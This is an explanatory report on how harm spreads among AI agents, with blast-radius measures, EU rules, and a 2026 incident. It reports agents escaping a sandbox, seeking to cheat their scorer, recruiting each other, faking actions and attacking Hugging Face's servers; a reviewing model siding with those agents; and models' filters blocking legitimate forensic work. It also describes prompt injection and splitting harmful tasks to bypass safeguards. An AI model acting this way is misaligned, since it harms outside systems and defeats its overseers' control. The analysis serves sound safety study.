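# How far and how fast harm from one AI system can spread to others

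## What it means for one AI system's harm to spread to others

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had directed them to do it, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

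An error or an attack that begins in one AI system can damage others that the first system's operator never meant that system to affect. The harm's reach is the set of systems it affects. How large the reach becomes, and how quickly, depends a good deal on how the harm gets from one system to the next. People use "spread" for all the ways this happens, but only some of them resemble the spread of an infectious disease.

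### Agents and the links between them

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act on other systems as well as answer. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of planning a trip, where a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. In the loop, ordinary software gives the model a task and a list of tools, which are small programs for jobs such as sending an email or editing a file. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes its next request. This repeats until the agent finishes the task or someone stops it.

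An agent acts through accounts, and an account's permissions determine what the agent can read, change or delete, regardless of why it was given access. An assistant that can edit a customer database to correct addresses can also erase every address in it.

A model retains nothing from one run to the next unless software saves it. Developers therefore give agents a memory, usually a file or database where the agent saves notes for the software to load later. A shared file can also pass information between agents, since each can read what another writes. Much of this linking is deliberate. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that departments already depend on one another's work, so a human resources agent handling new staff has to coordinate with an IT agent that opens their accounts and a finance agent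 that sets up their pay. Common standards now exist for these links. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, from November 2024, links agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent Protocol, from April 2025, links agents to each other. Other links are accidental. OpenAI found that its agents' unauthorised communication often began when one agent left a note in an outside service as a memory aid. Other agents found the note and started using the same service to exchange messages.

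Reading another agent's output is dangerous because a model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as one run of text. Nothing reliably marks which parts it should obey and which it should only read. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by placing text in a web page, an email or a file, and an agent that reads the text obeys it as an instruction.

An AI model can write a prompt injection, which is text that another model mistakes for a command. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents that described the technique, then asked it for film reviews that would earn the highest possible score. When the instructions named another model as the scorer, the reviewer tried an injection in 4% of cases, and got the scorer to return 1,000 on a scale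 that ended at 10. When the instructions named human scorers, it never tried. The 4% rate is a poor guide to how often other models would do this, because the training documents had supplied the idea. But the mechanism carries over to other models. One model's output can work as a command to another even when no human attacker wrote it.

### Four routes from one system to many

An imaginary office has 100 AI assistants, one for each employee. They share a drive, send one another messages and run on the same model. One morning, assistant 1 goes wrong. The figures that follow are invented. Each is the number of assistants whose work is wrong or ruined at that point, including assistant 1.

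Suppose first that assistant 1 has permission to write to everyone's folders and overwrites them one after another, taking five minutes for each. This is direct action, meaning that one system, or a group of its copies, harms each target itself. The number of overwritten folders grows by 12 an hour. Ten copies would work ten times as fast, but the growth would still be linear. Switching assistant 1 off stops the damage from growing.

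Contagion works differently, because each affected system becomes a new source. Suppose assistant 1 reads an email with an injected instruction to falsify figures and to repeat the instruction in its outgoing messages. Within an hour, two other assistants have read those messages and begun to do the same, and each newly affected assistant affects two more in the following hour. The total affected runs 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, which is 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 after n hours, and during the sixth hour every assistant in the office has been affected. A real outbreak would slow towards the end, as more messages reached assistants already affected. Epidemiologists call the average number of new cases per case the reproduction number, which is two in this example. Switching off assistant 1 after the first hour does not stop the spread, because the two assistants it affected carry on without it.

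In a cascade, harm passes along dependencies through systems that are not themselves compromised. Suppose assistant 1, which keeps the price list, gets a price wrong. Ten sales assistants use the price in their quotes, and thirty billing assistants turn the quotes into invoices. All forty work correctly, but from a wrong price. If each hand-over takes an hour, 11 assistants are affected after one hour and 41 after two. The count stops there because no other assistant uses the prices. Once a billing assistant receives the right price, it will produce a correct invoice, whereas an assistant affected by contagion may also need cleaning, because the injected text can stay in its memory long after the source has gone.

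The last route is a shared fault, where one defect or trigger makes many similar systems fail without any of them passing the failure on. The bank changes the date format on its statements overnight, and the model that all 100 assistants run on misreads it. Each assistant makes the error on the first new statement it opens. Assistant 1 was only the first one anybody noticed failing, so isolating it does not protect the others.

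| Route | After 1 hour | After 3 hours | After 6 hours | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct action | 13 | 37 | 73 | Stopping assistant 1 |
| Contagion | 3 | 15 | 100 | Cleaning or cutting off every affected assistant |
| Cascade | 11 | 41 | 41 | Correcting the price and redoing the work that used it |
| Shared fault | 100 | 100 | 100 | Repairing or replacing the common model |

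After one hour contagion has the lowest count of the four, so anyone judging by early numbers would rank it the least dangerous, but it overtakes direct action in the fifth hour. This ranking depends on the rates, and software can act quickly. If assistant 1 needed one second per folder instead of five minutes, direct action would get through the whole office in under two minutes, before the contagious email had its second reader. Contagion overtakes direct action only if there is enough time and there are enough systems left to affect.

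Real incidents can combine these routes. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers themselves, so that harm was direct action. But OpenAI also lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among the causes, which is closer to contagion.

### How many, how fast and how badly

When people say that harm spread widely, they may mean that it affected many systems, that it moved quickly, or that it did serious damage, and knowing one of these tells you little about the others. An injected instruction that adds a joke to every assistant's email signature has a reach of 100 systems but does almost no harm. A single assistant that deletes the payroll the night before payday causes serious trouble for everyone due to be paid, though its reach is only one system. Speed is also separate from reach and damage. The misread bank statement affects the whole office at once, but one repair to the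 model ends the problem, while a wrong figure that spreads slowly through the quarterly accounts can cause damage for months before anybody checks.

The potential reach of harm, which security engineers call the blast radius, is everything the faulty or hijacked system could have damaged, while the realised reach is only what it did damage. Severity can also be potential or realised, and a count of affected servers measures neither. According to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the intruding agents obtained administrator rights on some of Hugging Face's internal systems and were able to alter code that the company keeps private, but it found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets.

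### Network effects, and systems that are safe alone

Hammond and colleagues' report for the Cooperative AI Foundation catalogues risks that arise, or get much worse, when many AI systems interact. It leaves out direct action by a single agent, because it excludes any risk that would look essentially the same with one system. It covers the other three routes, mostly under the heading of network effects. They define a network as a set of nodes, such as people, organisations or agents, and the connections between them. Network effects are the consequences of how the nodes, the connections and the overall pattern affect one another, so that a small change in one place can greatly change how the whole network behaves.

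They expect three changes as AI systems replace people in networks. The networks can grow much larger because software is easy to copy. AI systems pass on information and act faster than people do. Each node may also have many more connections, because a general-purpose agent can deal with almost anything. In the office example, the 100 would grow, the hour would shrink, and each affected assistant would go on to affect five or ten others instead of two.

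For contagion they rely on the work of others, including a demonstration that a single doctored image can set off a chain through a network of up to a million agents. For shared faults the argument is economic. Only a few firms can afford to build leading models, so a great many agents run on a few similar ones and have the same weaknesses. (They concede that cheaper competitors had begun to appear by early 2025.)

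In one experiment on cascading errors, GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. GPT-4 had written ten factual questions on each article, and after each rewrite GPT-3.5 was tested on how many it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. If the rate of loss was constant, each rewrite lost about 6% of the remaining correct answers, an error rate that an editor might well accept in a single article. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a current one would probably lose less each time, but even a small loss would compound as long as each rewrite worked only from the one before.

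Hammond and colleagues claim more broadly that a system can function as intended locally and still contribute to serious harm globally, so models that pass as safe one by one may be unsafe in combination. Reid and colleagues similarly write that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". This is hard to dispute as a point of logic, but Hammond and colleagues give only thin, though suggestive, evidence of how often it happens in practice.

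In one of their own experiments, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American rule of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian rule of pulling over to the left, then put both on the same simulated road. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. Neither driver was at fault by its own country's rules. The experiment shows how two sound systems can fail together, but nothing spread from one to the other, and there was no first faulty system to find.

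Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues (2024), which split a harmful coding task between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, and the pair succeeded 43% of the time. Calling both models "safe alone" is generous, because the weaker one was harmless only for lack of ability, and a person who wanted the harmful result decided how to split the work. Hammond and colleagues also discuss the most far-reaching version of the claim, that groups of advanced agents could develop goals that no member has, but they call this discussion speculative and offer no case study.

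### Why a test of one agent cannot show reach

Suppose a laboratory tests the office's assistant by itself and finds that it obeys an injected instruction one time in five. Whether the instruction would spread also depends on how many other assistants read each assistant's messages, which the test doesn't measure. With 3 readers, an affected assistant affects 0.6 others on average, and the chain soon dies out. With 20 readers, the same assistant affects 4 others on average, and at one round an hour every assistant in the office is affected by the fourth hour.

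Testing one assistant also can't show whether its failures are shared with the others. If each of the office's 100 assistants fails on 1% of days, an average of one fails per day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 0.01 to the 100th power, or 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If they all come from one common defect, all 100 fail together on 1% of days and none fail on the rest. A laboratory that tests one assistant will measure a 1% failure rate in both cases.

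To judge how far a cascade could spread, an inspector needs to know who uses the system's output. A wrong price from an assistant that keeps the price list spoils the work of forty other assistants, while the same wrong price from an assistant that keeps the lunch rota affects no one else's work. An inspector can't always identify the dangerous node by its size. Hammond and colleagues cite research on power grids in which the lines most likely to bring down the network were not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded.

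Testing one agent works best for direct action, where the agent's own abilities and permissions matter most. But agents that work together can do more than any of them could alone. The agents in OpenAI's July tests were supposed to work in isolation, each on its own task, so OpenAI was in effect running a great many single-agent tests side by side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that the agents found each other and together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some of them ran experiments that put their own task at risk to gain information for the rest.

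Tests of many agents together are harder to arrange. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no security testing of leading models that went beyond individual systems. Rival developers whose agents will interact in the real world might have to test them jointly, which is difficult when they have commercial secrets to protect. Large simulations are also expensive and hard to make realistic enough for their results to carry over to the real world. Testing is easier for an organisation that controls all the agents involved, and for that case Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages that expose the agents to real consequences only gradually.

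## Deployment scope and how reach is measured against it

An agent's deployment scope is the set of systems, data and actions that its operator has authorised it to use. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) defines a scope with four lists: the resources an agent may touch, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it may not carry out in one session. People often list only the systems, which misses some breaches, such as an agent deleting a payroll database that it was only authorised to read. The list of combinations covers actions that are acceptable separately but not together. For example, an assistant may have good reason to read confidential files and to email people outside the company, but if it reads the files and then sends an email, the email may include them.

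An agent's software permissions often differ from what somebody has authorised it to do. An administrator in a hurry may give a new agent an old account with far more access than the agent needs. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists over-broad access tokens as the typical precondition for attacks through cloud services. Another common mismatch occurs when the operator writes a limit into the agent's instructions, such as "only touch the test servers", but leaves the account's permissions unchanged. The agent can ignore that instruction, and an attacker can override it.

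### Four denominators for one incident

Expressing reach as a percentage requires a denominator, and there are at least four to choose from. In an invented example, a company sells an AI agent that installs updates on servers. One customer authorises its copy to work on 40 servers, but the account the customer gave it can log in to 120. Other agents at the same customer act on its requests, and with their help it could change 400 servers in all. Across all the seller's customers, the product runs on 10,000 servers. One night the customer's agent installs a broken update on 60 servers, and it was authorised to work on 35 of them.

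| Denominator | Servers | Reach of the harm | What the comparison tells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised by the operator | 40 | 150% | How the harm compares with the agent's mandate |
| Open to the agent's own permissions | 120 | 50% | How the harm compares with the access it held itself |
| Reachable with other agents' help | 400 | 15% | How much of the potential reach became real |
| Whole installed base | 10,000 | 0.6% | How much of the product's market the incident touched |

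The seller can truthfully tell the press that the fault affected 0.6% of the servers running its product, while the customer can truthfully say that the agent broke 50% more servers than it was authorized to touch.

The 150% figure, which divides 60 broken servers by 40 authorised ones, reveals little about the breach, although it looks the most damning. It shows only that at least 20 of the broken servers were outside the scope, and all 60 could have been. Adding the share of broken servers that were outside the scope (25 of 60, or 42%) makes the breach clearer, and reporting the two groups separately is clearer still. The agent broke 35 of the 40 servers it was authorised to use (88%) and 25 of the 360 others it could have reached (7%).

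The denominators can also change. If the customer rewrites the authorisation afterwards to cover all 400 servers, the 150% becomes 15% and the 42% becomes zero, though the same 60 servers are broken. If the seller doubles its sales, 0.6% becomes 0.3%. The comparison is only meaningful if the operator recorded and dated the scope before the agent started work.

In this example the agent's potential reach is 400 servers and its realised reach is 60, or 15%. The controls may have kept the figure that low, but it would be the same if the agent had come to the end of its list, or if an engineer had happened to be awake to stop it. The 400 servers are the most that this one agent could change, but a shared fault in the model could affect all 10,000.

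### When the authorised number is zero

An agent being tested in a sealed environment is not authorised to act on any outside system. If it gets out and harms some, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the ratio of outside systems harmed to outside systems authorised is undefined because the denominator is zero. The share of outside harm that broke the scope is 100% however many systems were harmed. Neither measure can distinguish harm to one server from harm to a thousand.

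If the ratio is calculated by counting the machines inside the test environment, it depends on how engineers divided that environment. If an agent has authority over two test machines and breaks into 30 servers elsewhere, the ratio is 1,500%. If the engineers had split the same test environment into 20 smaller virtual machines, the same break-in would give 150%.

When harm from one AI agent spreads to other systems, the incident report has to give the number of systems affected and the number of organisations that own them. Neither count measures severity, so the report also needs to cover what the agent could do on each system and what it did.

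### Counting what an agent could reach

Writers on AI security often use "blast radius" loosely. For example, Mostafavi (2026) writes in the introduction to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* that giving a model tools makes the blast radius of a successful prompt injection expand "exponentially", but does not say what quantity grows or what it grows with.

Reach can be calculated exactly from a permission graph, a map of which agents, accounts and systems can act on which others. In the server example, an engineer would start at the agent and mark everything its own accounts can act on, which is 120 servers and, say, three other agents. The engineer would next mark everything those three agents can act on, then everything that any newly marked agent or account can act on, and stop when a round adds nothing new. The marks would then cover a total of 400 servers.

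*SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on agents and their permissions, finds the same idea in earlier work, which defines the scope of an impact as all the resources that a subject can access in a permission graph. It also reports versions based on network connections, data flows or the meaning of text. One measure, made for the Model Context Protocol, uses the authority that an agent perceives itself to have, based on the text in its current context. This perceived authority could be much smaller than the agent's real authority until somebody tells the agent what its account can do.

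Shi and colleagues also give a reason to measure what an agent could do instead of predicting what it will do. They prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent and permission set, whether the agent will ever break its permissions. For example, an agent could be instructed to simulate another program and to delete the root directory if and only if that program finishes. Deciding whether this agent will break its permissions would require deciding whether the program finishes, which no general method can do for every program (the halting problem).

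The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because it concerns all possible agents with unlimited time. An engineer can still check one particular agent that stops after 100 steps. An engineer can also avoid the problem by restricting the agent's permissions. If the agent's account can't delete the root directory, it doesn't matter whether the simulated program finishes. A permission graph similarly sets an upper limit on reach without predicting behaviour.

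The limit is only as accurate as the graph, however. A flaw in a server's software can let an agent in without permission, and the graph will omit that link until someone finds it. The graph also shows only whether an agent has a permission, not how the agent uses it. Shi and colleagues discuss an AI phone assistant, reported in December 2025, that had permission to tap the screen but tapped so fast that anti-bot systems froze users' accounts.

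### A limit that holds along a chain of agents

Agents often pass part of a task to other agents, and a careless hand-over can widen what harm could reach. Muruaga proposes an authorisation system that prevents this. A person gives a task to a main agent, which may delegate to a sub-agent, which may delegate again. At each hand-over, software outside the model works out the new scope. The sub-agent may use only what is allowed to both its parent and its own role, and it inherits every forbidden combination.

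Each agent in the chain also has a risk budget. Every resource r carries a score, blast(r), between 0 and 1, and using the resource spends that much of the budget. Muruaga defines the maximal blast radius of the agent at position i in the chain, pᵢ, as

BR_max(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(pᵢ) − β_consumed(pᵢ)}

Here R(S(pᵢ)) is the list of resources in the agent's scope, β_max is its budget ceiling, and β_consumed is how much the chain has used so far. The maximal blast radius is every resource that the agent is allowed to use and that fits within the remaining budget.

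The scores combine how many people or systems a resource affects (weight 0.4), how hard it would be to undo damage to it (0.4) and how sensitive its data are (0.2). Muruaga gives five illustrative scores: 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document, 0.72 for a customer's personal record, 0.78 for sending an email outside the company and 0.88 for a production database.

Suppose all five are in scope throughout and the main agent starts with a budget of 1.0, which covers any of them. By default, the budget ceiling drops by 30% at each hand-over, so the first sub-agent has 0.7, which covers only the document and the calendar entry. The second has 0.49, which covers the same two, and the third has 0.343, which covers only the calendar entry.

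Muruaga proves that the set can never grow along the chain, provided that the scope never widens, the ceiling never rises and each sub-agent starts with its parent's usage already counted against the ceiling. Without the last condition, a hijacked agent could escape its own limit by delegating. Suppose the ceiling stays at 1.0 and the main agent has used 0.40 on the team document. The remaining 0.60 is not enough for the customer record, but a sub-agent that started with the full 1.0 would have enough.

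Under the theorem, the blast radius never grows, but it can stay flat, as Muruaga acknowledges. Muruaga adds that the default 30% cut makes the bound strictly decreasing. This is true of the bound, but the set of resources need not shrink with it. In the example, the set was the same for the first and second sub-agents.

The set is also a poor guide to total damage. The main agent's budget of 1.0 is enough for any one of the five resources but not for all of them, since their scores add up to 2.92. With several sub-agents, the set can instead understate the total. The theorem compares positions along a single chain, but ten sub-agents working in parallel, each with its own copy of the remaining budget, could together use ten times that budget. To prevent this, they would all have to share one budget.

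Muruaga tested the software on 99 chains of two to eight hand-overs, and all behaved as the theory predicts. Muruaga also wrote those tests, so they are better evidence that the program matches the definitions than that the definitions match real attacks. InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks, provides a more independent test. With a complete list of forbidden combinations, the system blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to do direct harm succeeded because each needed only one action within the agent's scope. The proof also assumes that nobody can compromise the software that enforces the limits, so it doesn't cover an agent that gets round that software.

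### Direct and effective radius

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, uses "blast radius" for a distance between two actions, where Muruaga uses it for a set of resources. Parisel draws an organisation as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0, divisions at depth 1, departments at depth 2 and teams at depth 3. For actions on two different resources, the distance depends on the smallest unit that contains both:

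d = F × 2^−(2D+1)

D is the depth of that unit, and F is a weight between 1 and 2 for the sensitivity of the resources. Leaving F aside, two resources in the same team are 1/128 apart. The distance is 1/32 if they share only a department, 1/8 if they share only a division and 1/2 if they share only the company.

An agent's direct radius is the largest distance between any two actions it can take itself. Its effective radius also includes the actions of every agent it could influence. In Parisel's invented company, one agent can write to the wire-transfer system and to a queue of signing requests. Both belong to the Finance department, and the sensitivity weight is 1.75, so the direct radius is 1.75/32, or about 0.055. A second agent reads the same queue and the list of software due for release, which belongs to Engineering. Finance and Engineering share only a division, so including the second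 agent's actions gives the first agent an effective radius of 1.75/8, or about 0.219, four times its direct radius.

The same thing happens to three of the ten agents in the example. A reviewer who looked at each account separately would see three agents confined to Finance and might approve them all. The effective radius is useful because it shows reach that this review would miss. The factor of four means only that the reach extends one level higher in the organisation chart, and it doesn't imply four times as many systems or four times as much damage. The formula multiplies the distance by four for every level up the tree so that the sensitivity weight, which is at most 2, can't outrank a whole level.

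Measured reach also depends on a threshold that the company picks. Parisel counts one agent's influence on another only when they have a channel between them and the distance their actions span is at least that threshold. In the example the threshold is 0.21875, which is exactly the span of the three links in question. With a threshold of 0.25, none of those links would have counted, and the three agents would have gone back to a radius of about 0.055, even though what they could do would not have changed.

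Distance also ignores how many resources are involved, so an agent with a thousand servers in one team scores lower than an agent with two servers in different divisions. The distance between reading a database and deleting it is zero because both actions concern the same resource, a gap that Parisel acknowledges. Parisel also cautions that the effective radius assumes the worst about every link and is not evidence that one agent could actually command another.

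### Combining reach with probability and severity

An operator who has to choose between precautions also needs to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, both of whom work in the US Federal Reserve System but write for themselves, adapt the formula that banks use for credit losses. A bank multiplies the probability that a borrower defaults by the fraction of the loan it would lose and by the amount outstanding. For an agent this becomes

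expected harm ≈ probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Severity is the size of the damage times (1 − ψ), where ψ is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of then repairing it. Blast radius is everything the action could reach, including permissions that normally go unused but that an attacker would activate. Suppose again that a server agent is at work, with a 9.5% chance of doing something harmful during a task, and that a broken server costs €1,000. If the customer has an 80% chance of noticing in time and a 50% chance of then repairing the damage, ψ is 0.4 and severity is €600 per server. The expected harm is about €23,000 per task with a blast radius of 400 servers, but about €3,400 with the 60 servers that the agent actually broke. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether an analyst enters potential or realised reach.

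For the probability, Nagaraj and Lee assume that each step of a task carries the same small chance of harm, h. Over T steps the chance of at least one harmful action is

1 − (1 − h)^T

They write that doubling the number of steps raises this probability "super-linearly at small h", meaning more than proportionally, but the formula gives a less than proportional increase. If the probability over T steps is p, the probability over twice as many steps is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p², which is less than 2p whenever p is above zero. With h = 0.001, going from 100 to 200 steps raises the risk from 9.5% to 18.1%, slightly less than double, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps raises it from 63% to 86%. The risk less than doubles because some of the tasks that go wrong in the second half of the steps had already gone wrong in the first.

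Risk could still grow faster than the number of steps if h rose during the task, for instance because the agent built on its own earlier mistakes. If h doubled to 0.002 for the second hundred steps, the risk over 200 steps would be about 26%, well over twice the 9.5% risk over the first hundred. Expected harm could also grow faster than the number of steps if the agent gained access to more systems as it worked. Either may well be true of real agents, but showing it would require evidence about them, because the formula holds h constant and doesn't include reach.

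Nagaraj and Lee's warning against multiplying averages is better supported. An attack can raise the chance of harm, suppress detection and make the agent use permissions it normally doesn't, all at the same time. Suppose that on nine days in ten the server agent has a 1% chance of causing harm and would reach 40 servers. On the tenth day it is under attack, with a 50% chance of harm and a reach of 400. The average probability is 5.9% and the average reach is 76 servers, so multiplying them gives about 4.5 servers a day. The true average is about 20, nearly all of it from the days under attack. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, which also uses invented parameters, the true average was 2.1 times the product of the averages.

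An expected value can also make a disaster look small. A one-in-a-million chance of breaking 10,000 servers gives an expected loss of a hundredth of a server. Shi and colleagues leave likelihood out of their risk score for this sort of reason. They score an action for confidentiality, irreversibility and reach, and take the highest of the three, so that a low score on one cannot dilute a high score on another. This method suits software deciding whether to allow a single action, but it is less useful to someone dividing a budget between a common small harm and a rare large one.

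### How European law measures reach

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses "reach" in yet another sense, to mean roughly how widely a model is used. The closest equivalent in the server example is the installed base of 10,000. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms can build into their products. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either "due to their reach" (the models' reach) or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to propagate at scale across the value chain, which includes the firms that build on a model.

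The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk after weighing the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act. One criterion is whether the model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach, which the Annex presumes once the model has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no threshold. Passing 10,000 business users does not by itself put a model in the systemic-risk category. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, however many users it has.

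The safety and security chapter of the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, lists features that contribute to systemic risk. One is that the risk grows with the model's reach. Others are compounding or cascading effects and high velocity, which means that the harm can materialise quickly, possibly faster than anyone can mitigate it. The Code sets no figure for velocity, so developers have to judge what counts as fast.

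A count of users is a poor measure of what a model's agents have permission to do. Suppose 10,000 European firms use one model as a chatbot with no tools, while 50 hosting companies use another to run agents, each with administrator rights over 2,000 servers. Only the first model meets the presumption of high impact, but it cannot act on any system, whereas the second model's agents can act on 100,000 servers. The count is a better measure of how many users a shared fault could affect. If the chatbot misreads a new tax rule, it may give all 10,000 firms the same bad advice.

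User counts also leave out victims who are not users. A model still in its developer's own tests may have no business users, yet agents in such tests can reach other companies' servers, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The EU's texts take some account of permissions. Annex XIII requires the Commission to consider a model's autonomy and the tools it has access to, and the Code treats access to tools as a source of risk. But neither sets a threshold for autonomy or tool access comparable to the 10,000 business users, and a list of tools does not show which accounts an agent holds or how many systems it can change through them.

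## How far AI agents went beyond their permitted scope in 2026

In 2026 several AI companies and one government institute found that agents they were training or testing had acted on other people's systems without authorisation. Comparing the harm with the permitted scope requires knowing, for each incident, what the agents were allowed to access, what they reached, how long they continued, who noticed and what stopped them. Most of these facts are public for the attack on Hugging Face, but the accounts of the smaller incidents have gaps, some of them large.

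### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent's scope covered its own sandbox (a sealed computing environment), the practice program and an internal store of software it could install, but no other agent and nothing on the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have, to measure the most that the models could do.

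Many of the agents had a task with no solution. According to METR, ExploitGym's designers estimate that the specified flaw cannot be exploited in 30–40% of the tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI found its agents misbehaved most when a task was potentially impossible and they had plenty of time.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in training lacked a file it needed on 12 May and left a note in the software store asking other agents to upload it. The next day other agents began to find notes like this and add their own, and the store became a message board. OpenAI replaced the store in early July, which wiped the board, and restarted its tests on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. By the evening of 8 July some of them had built a new board.

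METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July. Much of the traffic was about cheating. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flags, but they expected the scorer to check a record of their work and reject any flag obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and passed. Instead, they looked for information about the scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face in the hope of finding it there.

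According to OpenAI, between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the server programs that process the datasets users upload. More seriously, they gained administrator-level access to one cluster of machines and created a privileged program in a second. They also took credentials for the company's private network and messaging system, copied four private code repositories, and changed one private repository, though the change never went into use. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access in several clusters in less than 13 hours.

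The agents used accounts belonging to other companies' customers. They took over an environment that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud computing company, and worked from there. They kept credentials and attack files in a user's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Quartz (2026) gave OpenAI's total as four accounts at four services. The agents had no authority over any of these systems, so their overreach can be measured only as a count, not as a ratio to the access they were permitted.

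### Nine days before OpenAI recognised its own agents

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, locked the agents out on 13 July and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The Record reported that the company's staff tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so they ran an openly available model on the company's own machines.

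On 17 July OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert about agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure started a separate investigation. The investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the breach. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack. This was nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers and a week after Hugging Face locked them out.

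OpenAI's staff had seen signs much earlier. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board and getting on to the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents and their board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had overloaded the software store, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed its cyber tests two days later. Some staff therefore knew two weeks before the attack that the agents were communicating, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the message board.

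At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the main coordinators. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process rather than exhausted budgets. This stoppage accounts for more of the drop in activity than either company's defences. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and OpenAI shut the test down on 20 July. The agents might have reached a good deal further if the coordinators had kept running for another day.

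### Direct action against the target, recruitment among the agents

The agents harmed Hugging Face directly, but participation in the attack spread from one agent to another, which looks more like contagion.

METR identified 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. About 20% of them were participating when one agent showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server. Another agent repeated the result and posted it, and participation soon rose above 90%. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and unethical. They joined because they expected the results to help everyone on the board, and because they generally tended to help other agents.

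Some agents gave orders to others. One, whose name began with PHASEONE, sent out hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted its work often passed parts of it on, and of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE. It also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to risk their own tasks in experiments for the group. One recruiter told an agent that the agent's own score was already lost and that the experiment would save hundreds of others.

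The spread only loosely resembles contagion, though. Most agents found the board while searching the software store for a way to cheat, so they were already misbehaving when they arrived. About 95% of the attackers ran on one research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for working with other agents. Near-identical agents with the same problem may well do the same thing without any persuasion. The growth also depended partly on when OpenAI launched new agents. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours only 76 had. Many more joined when OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

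A clearer example of one agent's harm enabling another's occurred inside OpenAI on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the software store, and used them to regain administrator access. The keys and code had remained there after the earlier agents were stopped, so the two groups did not need to exchange messages.

### What the outside investigators could check

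The figures of 1,200, 70,000 and 700 come from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, with a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work. The figure of 41 workers and the dates of OpenAI's response come from OpenAI, whose report the investigators were not asked to confirm.

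The number of agents on the board is fairly reliable, because a simple text search for agents that had used it returned 1,196 records. The number of attackers depends more on judgement, since some of the agents may have taken part only briefly. Many records ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), far more than three people could read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR caught the model making errors and taking the side of the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied. At least 96 of the records also contained actions the agents had faked, though all the fakes METR found were small tests.

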